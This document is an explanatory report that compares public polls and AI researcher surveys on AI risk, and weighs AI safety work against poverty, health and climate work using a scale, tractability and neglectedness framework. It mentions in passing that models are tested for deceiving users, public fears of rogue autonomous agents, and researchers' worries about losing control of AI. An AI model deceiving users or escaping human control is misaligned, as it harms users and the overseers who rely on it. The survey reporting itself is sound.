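# Public attitudes toward AI risk, and whether researchers should work on poverty, health or climate instead

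## The question and the terms it needs

When asked directly, 73 percent of American adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that future artificial intelligence (AI) systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But hardly anyone names AI unprompted as the country's main problem. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, which tracks what Americans name, 1 percent of answers in September 2026 fell under "Advancement of computers/technology", the category closest to AI.

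That gap bears on a practical dispute about skilled labour. Poverty, disease and climate change do great harm now, and some people think that the skilled people going into AI would do more good working on those problems. Others think that AI itself is the most urgent problem a capable person could work on. Both sides address the engineers and scientists who build AI systems, the smaller number of researchers who try to make those systems safe, and students who have not yet chosen a field. The same advice can have quite different effects depending on who follows it. A safety researcher who leaves to work on malaria reduces the amount of safety work being done, while an engineer who leaves a product team does not. A student who chooses malaria gives up only a career they have not started. Funders face a similar choice about where to give their money.

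### Kinds of harm and kinds of work

AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from AI, from present harms to catastrophes. Present harms are those AI already causes or worsens, such as fraud, false information, bias and job loss. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a pandemic or nuclear war. Existential risk is the chance of a catastrophe that would end humanity or permanently disempower it. People who say they worry about AI may have any of these in mind. Quinnipiac's respondents were more worried about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) doing it.

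AI safety research is technical and policy work meant to keep AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse. It includes testing whether a model will deceive its users and drafting rules for reporting accidents. Applied AI for social benefit means using AI on problems such as disease, poverty, disasters or emissions, for example by building a model that forecasts floods. Much humanitarian and climate work involves no AI, so "moving to health" could mean building AI diagnostic software or running a vaccination programme.

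Two kinds of work are complementary when more of one raises the value of the other. For example, a reliable way to detect when a diagnostic model is guessing would make that model more useful to a clinic. People disagree about whether safety research and beneficial applications are usually complementary.

### Concern and salience

Concern is how worried people say they are when a pollster names the problem. Salience is how easily a problem comes to mind compared with other problems, or how high people rank it among them.

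Suppose an interviewer asks all 1,000 residents of a town below an old dam how worried they are about it, and 700 answer "very" or "somewhat". A week later, a colleague asks the same residents to name the town's biggest problem, and 400 name rents, 250 the closed clinic and 10 the dam. These answers are consistent, because a person can worry about the dam and still think first of the rent. Concern about the dam is high, but its salience is low. Neither result is an estimate of how likely the dam is to fail, which would require an engineer's assessment.

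Quinnipiac's question about human survival measures concern, while Gallup's measures salience. In July, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults by telephone an open-ended question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents could evidently name more than one problem, because the September answers add up to 133 percent. The low figure for technology is therefore not simply the result of limiting each person to one answer.

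Political scientists care about the difference because salience affects who decides policy. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) draw on earlier research to argue that elites and institutions largely determine policy on low-salience issues, even where the public has a clear preference. Their paper, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, is about how to mobilise the public over AI, and it argues for raising the issue's salience.

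### Good done per extra unit of resources

People who compare causes often rely on three properties. Scale is how large a problem is, neglectedness is how little is already spent on it, and tractability is how far more work would reduce it. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with social impact, sets out a quantitative version in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, and credits the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving with the original. It uses the word "solvability" for tractability. The three factors multiply:

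**Good done per extra person or dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness**

where

- scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

The middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra person or dollar. A hypothetical comparison shows how the units work, with good measured in years of healthy life.

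| Factor | Unit | Problem A (1,000 people at work) | Problem B (100,000 people at work) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Healthy years per 1% of the problem solved | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Tractability | % solved per 1% more resources | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neglectedness | % more resources per extra person | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Product | Healthy years per extra person | 100 | 10 |

Problem B is ten times as large as problem A, but a hundred times as many people already work on it, so one more person does a tenth as much good on B as on A.

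Since the terms cancel, the equation is true by definition, and disputes are over the numbers that go into it. Tractability is usually the hardest to estimate because it requires a forecast. 80,000 Hours once scored it by qualitative judgement and later redefined it as the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, which announced the revision, says that a doubling might cut the damage from an easy problem by 10 to 100 percent but solve only another 1 percent of a slow one.

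Doubling the resources for a problem is a much larger step than adding one researcher, and the size of the step matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so later money and labour achieve less. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling produces about the same amount of progress. If a doubling solves 10 percent of a problem on such a curve, the first 1 percent of added resources solves about 0.14 percent of it, rather than the 0.1 percent that simple division gives.

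Neglectedness is easier to count but easy to misread. According to 80,000 Hours, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on factory farming, which makes factory farming over 1,000 times more neglected. But a problem may be neglected because nobody knows how to make progress on it, and in that case neglect is not a reason to work on it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which accounts for a huge share of ill health. Few institutes study its causes directly, partly because many scientists think it is very hard to solve. Much of the progress on ageing has probably come from general biomedical research, which a count of dedicated institutes would miss. Work on AI safety is hard to count for a similar reason, because companies that want dependable products do some reliability work whether or not they call it safety.

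How broadly a problem is defined also affects how promising it looks. "Malaria" will look more promising than "global health", because malaria is an unusually good opportunity within the larger field. A comparison between a narrow programme of AI safety research and the whole of climate change is therefore skewed from the start.

Judgments of scale depend on values. In 80,000 Hours' scoring table, a 1 percent reduction in the risk of extinction scores the same as saving 1 billion years of healthy life each year, and the table gives ending extreme poverty as an example of that scale. The organisation takes a longtermist view, which gives great weight to the effects of present actions on future generations. It concedes that such comparisons are extremely uncertain and sensitive to a person's worldview, and it invites readers with other values to use their own definition of scale. A reader who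 gives less weight to people not yet born can accept the formula and still rank problems differently.

### One engineer with two job offers

Suppose that an engineer, Leila, has two job offers. One is from a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, whose 20 staff do 4,000 units of good a year, an average of 200 each. The other is from a team that forecasts malaria outbreaks, whose 4 staff do 400 units, an average of 100 each. Her decision depends on how much good she would add to each, rather than on these averages. She would add 60 units as the malaria team's fifth member but only 50 as the testing group's twenty-first, because the testing group has already assigned its most valuable tasks.

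Those 50 and 60 units are marginal values, meaning the difference one more person or dollar makes, not the average so far. The opportunity cost of a choice is the good that the best alternative use of the same time or money would have done. If Leila joins the testing group, her opportunity cost is the 60 units she would have added on malaria, so by these numbers she should take the malaria job.

Suppose a second applicant, Tomas, would add 40 units at the testing group or 20 on malaria. Leila is better at both jobs, but Tomas gives up only half a unit of malaria work for each unit of safety work, while Leila gives up 1.2. Safety is therefore his comparative advantage, the work he can do while giving up less good elsewhere than others would. Together they add 100 units if Tomas joins the testing group and Leila works on malaria, but only 70 if they swap.

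Real candidates do not know these numbers, and their aptitude may matter more than the differences between fields. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers within a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, and warns that someone who finds the work totally demotivating will achieve almost nothing. It also tells readers to ask how likely someone else would be to do the work if they didn't. If the testing group could fill Leila's place with someone almost as good, her joining would add much less than 50 units.

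### The debate from 2015 to 2026

In 2015 researchers were still arguing about whether advanced AI was worth worrying about at all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that it was a year earlier, in his book *Superintelligence*. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and many AI researchers signed it. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to fear of overpopulation on Mars. People were also already arguing about priorities. That summer the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference of effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do the most good they can, and complained in Vox that talk of AI was crowding out talk of global poverty.

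On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Scientists who study pandemics and climate change also signed, but leaders from Meta did not. The organisers deliberately kept the text short. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that they wrote in a preamble that they wanted to open up discussion, because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks.

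The sentence is short, which made it easy to sign but limits what anyone can infer from it. The signatories gave no probability of extinction and endorsed no policy. They put AI beside pandemics and nuclear war without ranking the three, and did not mention poverty or climate change. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that immediate risks such as malicious use and misinformation should be confronted alongside the risk of extinction.

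*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 survey in which 70 percent of American voters agreed with the statement. Respondents could agree without ranking any other problem lower, so the result measures concern but not salience. Trippenbach and colleagues found that public searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low despite the statement.

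By 2026, leaders and staff of AI laboratories were issuing public warnings. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a September poll alongside warnings from industry figures, and Quinnipiac introduced its results with recent warnings about rogue AI agents and a debate over safety versus economic advantage in the race with China. Such warnings mainly give people reason to think the problem is larger in scale. They don't help much in judging whether one more researcher could reduce it. If they draw many people into the field, they also make the problem less neglected.

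This history has produced three positions on where skilled people should work. The first is that they should move to humanitarian and climate work, where the suffering is certain and many remedies are already known to work. The second is that AI risk should come first because a catastrophe could be irreversible and few people work to prevent one. The third is that safety research and beneficial applications support each other, so a society that wants AI to help with disease or emissions has reason to fund both.

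## How the public ranks AI risk against other problems

American pollsters measured concern about AI in several ways during 2026. Some named a particular danger and asked people how worried they were about it. Chapman University gave people a long list of fears and counted how many were afraid of each. Gallup asked people what was wrong with the country without suggesting any answers.

### When the pollster names the danger

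In a September Quinnipiac University Poll, 73 percent of respondents said they were concerned about human survival, with 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Another 14 percent were not so concerned, and 11 percent were not concerned at all. Quinnipiac asked about future AI systems that could potentially threaten survival, so even a person who puts the chance at one in a hundred could honestly answer "somewhat".

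Public First, a London polling firm, asked how large people thought the risk was, rather than how worried they were. It surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. According to The Express Tribune, 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. In total, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk. The 37 percent who chose one of the two strongest answers are close to the 38 percent in Quinnipiac's poll who were very concerned. A figure of 37 or 38 percent may be a better guide to how many Americans take the possibility seriously than either poll's headline number.

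CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose between two dangers, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. These results are compatible, since most people can worry about autonomous AI even if only a third rank it above another AI risk.

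Poll results also depend heavily on the answer options. *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that 39 percent of respondents to a Gallup and Bentley University survey said AI does more harm than good, compared with 53 percent in Quinnipiac's poll. Gallup let respondents say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 percent did, leaving 9 percent who saw more good than harm. Quinnipiac reported no such middle group, and 34 percent of its respondents expected more good than harm. The questions also differed in scope, with Gallup asking about society in general and Quinnipiac about people's day-to-day lives.

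Questions about how fast AI should develop show the same effect. Public First's poll for Politico offered two choices, and 48 percent chose to pause because AI is already "good enough", while 31 percent chose to continue for the sake of the benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety was evaluated, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found that most people preferred slowing development to stopping it. Many of those who chose a pause in the Politico poll might therefore have chosen a milder option if Public First had offered one.

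Support for regulation is less sensitive to such details. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. Distrust of the industry is probably part of the reason, since 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Still, about half of Public First's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

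Both September polls came after prominent warnings from the industry, which may have raised the numbers. But general unease about AI is several years old. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the share of people more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. It has changed little since, at 51 percent in 2024, 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026, when only 9 percent were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac's September result on harm and good had also changed little since March.

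Milder feelings are also common. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults between 31 March and 2 April to tick every word that described how they felt about advances in AI, 54 percent chose "cautious", 47 percent "concerned" and 38 percent "skeptical". Far fewer people ticked "concerned" than told Quinnipiac they were concerned about survival, probably because YouGov asked about advances in general and also offered gentler words.

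### Lists of fears

Chapman University has surveyed Americans about their fears since 2014. In spring 2026, it polled just over 1,200 people, and 61.1 percent said they feared corrupt government officials, the most common fear. AI harming the political process came third at 51.9 percent, and AI hurting the economy came seventh at 49.7 percent, according to Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear*.

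Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reported that both of those fears ranked above climate change. But fears of AI replacing people at work and harming personal relationships ranked just below climate change. So whether Americans fear AI more than climate change depends on which harm the survey names. The AI fears that reached the top ten are also about politics and the economy, whereas Quinnipiac and Public First asked about extinction.

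Small gaps in a ranking like this mean very little. *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) ranked fear of AI above fear of a loved one getting cancer. Chapman's figures were 51.9 percent for AI harming politics and 51.8 percent for a loved one becoming seriously ill, a difference of about one person in a sample of 1,200. The survey's margin of error is 3.79 percentage points, and Popular Science noted that the order of the third to tenth places is a matter of chance.

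New questions and a drop in at least one competing fear may account for much of AI's rise into the top ten in 2026. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) had already found that 46.8 percent of respondents feared AI replacing people in the workforce, although Popular Science called 2026 the first year in which Chapman asked about AI. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), the figure was 49.2 percent, almost the same as the 49.7 percent who feared AI hurting the economy, the seventh-ranked fear in 2026. Fear of corrupt officials fell from 69.1 percent in 2025 to 61.1 percent in 2026.

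The 2024 and 2025 lists also included climate change affecting the place where the respondent lives. It scored 38.4 percent in 2024 and 41.5 percent in 2025, behind AI and jobs both times. People might answer differently about climate change as a global problem, since many who fear it expect the worst effects elsewhere.

People rated each fear in Chapman's survey separately, and the ranking comes from sorting the results afterwards. Nobody had to say whether AI or climate change deserved more attention, so someone could be afraid of everything on the list and still spend no time thinking about AI. David Brancaccio, Marketplace's correspondent, said on air that the ranking could serve as a priority list for people who want to make the world better, but Chapman's method doesn't support that use.

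Surveys that make people choose between dangers are more useful for learning how the public ranks AI risk. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans which of several threats was most likely to cause human extinction, and far more picked nuclear war than AI. That was before the warnings and incidents of 2026, so the answer may have changed.

### What people name unprompted

AI ranks much lower when Gallup asks Americans an open question about the country's most important problem. The table shows the share who named selected problems each month from March to September 2026.

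| Problem named (%) | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, poor leadership | 28 | 28 | 26 | 26 | 28 | 25 | 30 |
| High cost of living, inflation | 10 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 13 |
| Poverty, hunger, homelessness | 5 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Healthcare | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Environment, pollution, climate change | <0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
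| Advancement of computers/technology | <0.5 | 1 | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Cancer, diseases, viruses | 0 | 0 | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 |

Neither technology nor the environment rose above 1 percent in those seven months. In a poll of 1,200 people, 1 percent is 12 people, so the change from under half a percent in July to 1 percent in August could reflect only a handful of answers. Disease scored lower than both, although people worried about medical costs probably answered "healthcare". The 1 percent for technology doesn't show that the public wants researchers to leave AI for climate change or medicine, because the environment and disease scored no higher.

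Poverty scores higher, at 3 to 6 percent, but Gallup asks about problems facing "this country". A person who cares a great deal about malaria in Nigeria or hunger in Yemen has no reason to mention either. The poverty respondents mention is mostly American, and Gallup groups it with homelessness. The humanitarian work that competes with AI for skilled people is often in much poorer countries, and Gallup's question does not measure how highly Americans rank it.

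A second series of open questions had similar results. Napolitan News (2025) reported in October 2025 that 36 percent of 2,000 registered voters named the economy as the most important issue, 25 percent politics, 12 percent immigration, 6 percent healthcare and 2 percent climate. Napolitan News (2026) says it sorts these answers with Sensemaker, software that runs on Google's Gemini AI model. Economic issues also come first when it asks voters to choose from a list.

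By November even more Americans saw prices as the country's top problem. *U.S. Satisfaction Drops to 18% as Republicans' Mood Sours* (Brenan, 2026) reports on a Gallup poll of Americans taken from 4 to 19 November, after the midterm elections. About 20 percent named the cost of living as the top problem and another 16 percent named the economy in general, according to UA.News' *Задоволеність ситуацією у США впала до 18%*, a Ukrainian report on the same poll. In September those figures were 13 and 11 percent.

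### How 73 percent and 1 percent can both be true

People can worry about AI and still name another problem first. The 73 percent in Quinnipiac's poll who are concerned about human survival include people who are only "somewhat" concerned as well as people who worry about it intensely.

Respondents to Gallup's September poll gave only about 1.3 answers each, excluding those with no opinion. AI is therefore usually counted only if it is the first problem a person thinks of, or occasionally the second.

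The two questions also cover different times and places. Quinnipiac asked about future systems and all of humanity, while Gallup asks about the country today. A person could consider AI the greatest danger of the next 30 years and still honestly answer "inflation" to Gallup's question. The same is true of climate change if she expects its worst effects later or elsewhere.

Gallup's American table has no category for AI, so answers about AI have to go under other categories. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) described a worldwide Gallup survey with a similar question, in which people answered in their own words and Gallup grouped the answers into categories. In the American table, "computers are taking over" would fit under technology. But "AI is taking our jobs" could go under technology or unemployment, and "Congress won't regulate AI" might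 well go under government. Gallup publishes no rule for such cases with the table.

Some answers about AI could be counted in other categories, though probably not many. In September, unemployment and jobs stood at 1 percent and other non-economic problems at 5 percent. If all of those answers were about AI, which is very unlikely, adding them to the technology category would bring AI to 7 percent, less than a quarter of the figure for government. The AI figure could be much higher only if many of the answers counted under government were complaints about AI.

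Other problems show the same drop, which suggests that most of it comes from the type of question rather than anything specific to AI. Healthcare is the clearest case. In Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time*, 73 percent of adults called the affordability of healthcare a very big problem when Pew asked about it by name in April 2026. In the same month, 3 percent named healthcare when Gallup asked people to name a problem themselves.

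On 1–19 October, Gallup telephoned 1,057 registered voters and asked how important each of 11 issues was to their vote, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). Climate change ranked last, but 29 percent called it extremely important, according to *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections* (UA.News).

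| Problem | When the pollster names it | When people answer Gallup in their own words |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 73% concerned about human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, September) | 1% technology (September) |
| Healthcare | 73% call its affordability a very big problem (Pew Research Center, April) | 3% (April) |
| War with Iran | 47% of voters call it extremely important (UA.News, October) | 7% war in the Middle East (September) |
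| Climate change | 29% of voters call it extremely important (UA.News, October) | 1% environment, pollution, climate change (September) |

The figures in the middle column come from different questions, so they can't be used to rank the four problems. Each row only compares answers about a single problem. The 1 percent doesn't show that Americans are indifferent to AI, just as the 3 percent doesn't show that they are indifferent to medical bills.

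Some serious problems may come to mind less easily because they are abstract. Rowland, in *Poll*, reported on a survey of 2,527 registered voters from 5 to 7 October, who each picked their top three issues from a list of 21. Inflation made the top three for 46 percent of them, but the national debt and government spending for only 13 percent, in a year when the federal government spent more on interest than on defence. Karlyn Bowman, who has studied public opinion since the 1970s, told Rowland that everyone feels price rises, whereas the debt is abstract and people don't think about it in their daily lives. An AI catastrophe is even more abstract, because it hasn't happened. By the same reasoning, job losses and fraud caused by AI should become prominent concerns sooner than extinction, since people encounter them at work and on their phones.

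This account is harder to reconcile with the 17 percent of Americans who say they are almost certain that AI could destroy humanity. If they really are, it is odd that so few of them call AI the country's main problem. Some may expect it to happen only in the distant future, as the Politico question seems to have set no date. Others probably chose the strongest answer to express alarm or dislike of the technology, without a settled belief about the odds. It would be a mistake to treat the 17 percent as a forecast, or as a count of people who would change their vote or career over AI.

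Low salience can also change quickly. In Gallup (2026), mentions of immigration doubled from 10 percent in January to 20 percent in February, then fell to 8 percent by May. Mentions of war in the Middle East rose from under half a percent in February to 8 percent in April, in the year the war with Iran began. Gallup's total for all economic problems has ranged from 86 percent in February 2009 to 9 percent in September 2020. Concern about AI has been widespread since 2023 without a comparable jump in the technology category, but a serious accident could produce one within a month.

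### Age, party and country

Young adults have turned against AI faster than any other age group. In the Bentley-Gallup research, 47 percent of people aged 18 to 29 said in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 36 percent in 2025 and 27 percent in 2024. Over the past year, the share of this group who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 percent, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent. People this age are the most likely to be choosing a field of work, so advice about AI careers now reaches a more suspicious audience than it did two years ago.

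Worry about jobs is less clearly related to age. Gallup found that 75 percent of people aged 18 to 29 expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, compared with 84 percent of those aged 45 to 59. But Generation Z was the most pessimistic group about jobs in a Quinnipiac University poll in March. The two organisations divide the age groups differently and their questions may differ too, so the safer conclusion is that most people in every group expect losses. Among all adults in the Gallup survey, 79 percent expected fewer jobs. Pew asked about the next 20 years and found that 71 percent expected fewer jobs, up from 64 percent in 2024.

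Brancaccio noted that heavy users of AI worried about it less in Chapman's data, but couldn't tell from the data whether using AI makes people trust it or whether optimists about technology use it more. Gallup found that members of Generation Z had become more negative about AI even as they adopted it. Both findings can be true if frequent users worry less than other people at any one time while the whole generation becomes more negative.

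AI divides the parties less than many other issues. Seventy percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60 percent of Donald Trump's voters, although Trump has played down such fears. Pew found a wider gap, of 25 points, between Democrats and Republicans (including people who lean towards either party) on whether healthcare affordability is a very big problem. The parties are somewhat further apart on what to do about AI, with 58 percent of Harris voters wanting a pause, compared with 44 percent of Trump voters. Republicans are the group most willing to trust businesses with AI, but only 35 percent of them do, down from 41 percent a year earlier.

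Evidence from outside the United States is thinner, and most of it concerns which problems come to mind first. Gallup (2026) asked adults in 107 countries and areas to name their country's most important problem and sorted the answers into 12 broad categories. In the median country, 23 percent named the economy, 10 percent work and employment, 8 percent politics and government, and 7 percent safety and security. AI, climate change and health were not among these leading themes. People under 35 were more likely than older people to name the economy. Axios noted that Americans are unusual in how often they name government, which has been their most frequent answer for most of the past decade. So the problems that rank above AI in the United States are partly local, and some worry about AI elsewhere could have been counted under work.

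### What people want from AI

Hopes for AI centre on science and medicine. In September, CBS News found optimism about scientific advances alongside worry about jobs. In its earlier poll of 13–15 May, CBS News (2026) asked what people thought AI companies were trying to encourage. Seventy-one percent said scientific and medical advances, and 68 percent said making tasks easier. But 78 percent said replacing human workers, and the same share said more power for the companies themselves.

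Chapman also found that people were more hopeful than afraid about new ways to produce clean energy and medical advances that would help people live longer. They were more worried than hopeful about companies using technology to monitor employees, genetically engineered babies and romantic relationships with AI. Critics of the AI rush would like researchers to move into fields such as clean energy and medicine. Hope for progress in those two fields is compatible with either an AI career or a conventional one.

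People who support the goal don't necessarily trust AI to do the work. Quinnipiac found in March that Americans were divided over AI's effect on healthcare. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, people still thought AI was worse than humans at giving medical advice, although the share who said so had fallen by five points since 2023. A CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,500 adults on 16–19 March found that those who wouldn't want AI to handle their finances or drive their taxi were also more likely to oppose its use in military analysis. Many of the answers about particular jobs seem to reflect a general distrust of machines in important roles.

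Many people still see a duty to pursue the benefits. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 35.6 percent agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create AI, given what it could do, and fewer disagreed. In addition, 46.2 percent disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create AI.

Of these polls, the Wisconsin survey also comes closest to asking what researchers should do. Its respondents wanted values such as safety, transparency and accountability to guide the development of AI research. That is a view about how to carry out the research, and it could apply equally to a malaria model or a chatbot. The survey doesn't show whether respondents would rather have a programmer work on AI safety, a vaccine or solar power, and poll results on fear of extinction or worry about prices don't show this either.

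## What AI researchers worry about and what they want prioritised

AI researchers, like the public, give very different answers about AI risk depending on the question. The median researcher puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 or 10 percent, but about 3 percent of researchers name existential risk when asked for their biggest worry about AI. The figures come from rival surveys, and each team has criticised the other's methods.

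### The worries researchers name themselves

The 3 percent comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London (UCL). The team started from 43,325 AI articles that appeared between January 2020 and February 2024 on arXiv, an online archive of research papers. In June 2024 they emailed 99,516 of the 165,226 authors, chosen at random. Over the next month 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed 4,260 of the finished surveys, which is 4.3 percent of the people emailed. The published response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started.

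Of these respondents, 77 percent worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest worked in industry or the public sector. The results therefore mostly reflect academic opinion rather than the views of staff at the companies that build the largest models.

The survey included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of them and drew up 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and placed each answer in up to three. The table shows a selection.

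| Worry | Share of answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6 |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9 |
| Misinformation | 8.8 |
| Jobs | 7.1 |
| Hype | 5.1 |
| Bias | 4.5 |
| Alignment and control (whether AI follows human values and instructions) | 4.0 |
| Existential risk | 3.4 |
| Advanced AI | 2.0 |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6 |
| Energy and resource use | 1.4 |
| Environment | 1.3 |
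| Human disempowerment | 1.0 |

The 3 percent depends partly on how the team categorised answers. It put the fear that we are "not ready" for human-level AI under safety, and the prediction of the "eventual disempowerment of humans" under disempowerment. Adding those two categories to existential risk, alignment and advanced AI gives at most 12 percent, since some answers fall into more than one category. That is still a small minority, but slightly larger than the share for malicious use. Some of the answers about malicious use may also concern catastrophes, because that category includes use by armed forces as well as criminals.

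O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a "normal" technology whose harms come mainly from how people use it, and they offer the 3 percent figure as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives. The figure shows that few researchers put extinction first. It doesn't show how concerned they are about extinction, because UCL's question, like Gallup's open question to the public, measures which issues come to mind most readily.

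Disbelief in very capable AI doesn't fully explain the low figure either. Half of respondents (51 percent) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, is inevitable. Only 5 percent of those who thought so named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who didn't. Those who didn't think AGI was inevitable were far more likely to name hype, at 10 percent against 2 percent.

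### More hopeful than the public

Eighty-seven percent of the UCL respondents thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. When Britain's Office for National Statistics surveyed the public in 2023, the figures were 57 and 28 percent. The 87 percent includes respondents who saw an even balance, so the share who thought the benefits were greater is smaller.

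The two groups differed much less over harms. From a list of harms, both most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, adds that researchers thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits. Evidently researchers can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want public debate to focus on the risks.

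Bao, Calice and Brossard found the same mixture in a 2025 paper on 2,352 AI scientists. They used a statistical method to group people by their pattern of answers. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, the largest group of scientists (40.9 percent) saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with only 21.2 percent of the public. Another 20.6 percent of scientists were simply positive, compared with 4.4 percent of the public.

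AI experts and the public show a similar gap in the United States. The 1,013 AI experts in Pew's 2025 comparison all lived there. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about surveys of researchers, reports that 56 percent of these experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of American adults. Both groups wanted more regulation.

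Researchers may be more hopeful because they know the technology better, or because they earn their living from it. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) raises the second possibility, noting that practitioners may gain pay and promotion from faster development. Its survey of 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, most of them European, found that 31 percent of practitioners would let companies train models on copyrighted work without consent, compared with 4 percent of the public. But the sample is small and was recruited through mailing lists and social media. In the much larger UCL survey, 47 percent of academic researchers and 43 percent of those in industry would require explicit permission from creators, compared with 37 percent of the British public in an earlier poll. A quarter of the public had answered "don't know", which explains part of the difference,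 but researchers don't seem to be protecting their own interests on this issue.

### Estimates of extinction or something similar

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, led the rival survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and paid those who responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results from the 2,778 who answered, about 15 percent of those contacted. Grace explains her methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

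Grace's team asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some randomly chosen respondents instead got a version about humans losing control of AI systems, and others got one limited to the next 100 years. The median answer was 5 percent for two of the wordings and 10 percent for the third. In the peer-reviewed paper on this round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. About 70 percent wanted the field to prioritise safety research more than it did.

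Grace and colleagues found that among respondents who expected more bad than good, 59 percent still gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

The latest round dates from December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio, the team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment rose from 5 to 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across all three wordings, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

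A fairly small shift in opinion could have doubled the median. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 once half of them answer 10 or more. In 2023, between 38 and 51 percent already did.

The December 2024 respondents agreed more about safety research than about the pace of AI development. Seventy-two percent wanted more or much more safety research, but not all of them wanted a slowdown. When AI Impacts asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster one, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. Support for a much slower pace had grown from 5 percent in 2023 to 9 percent.

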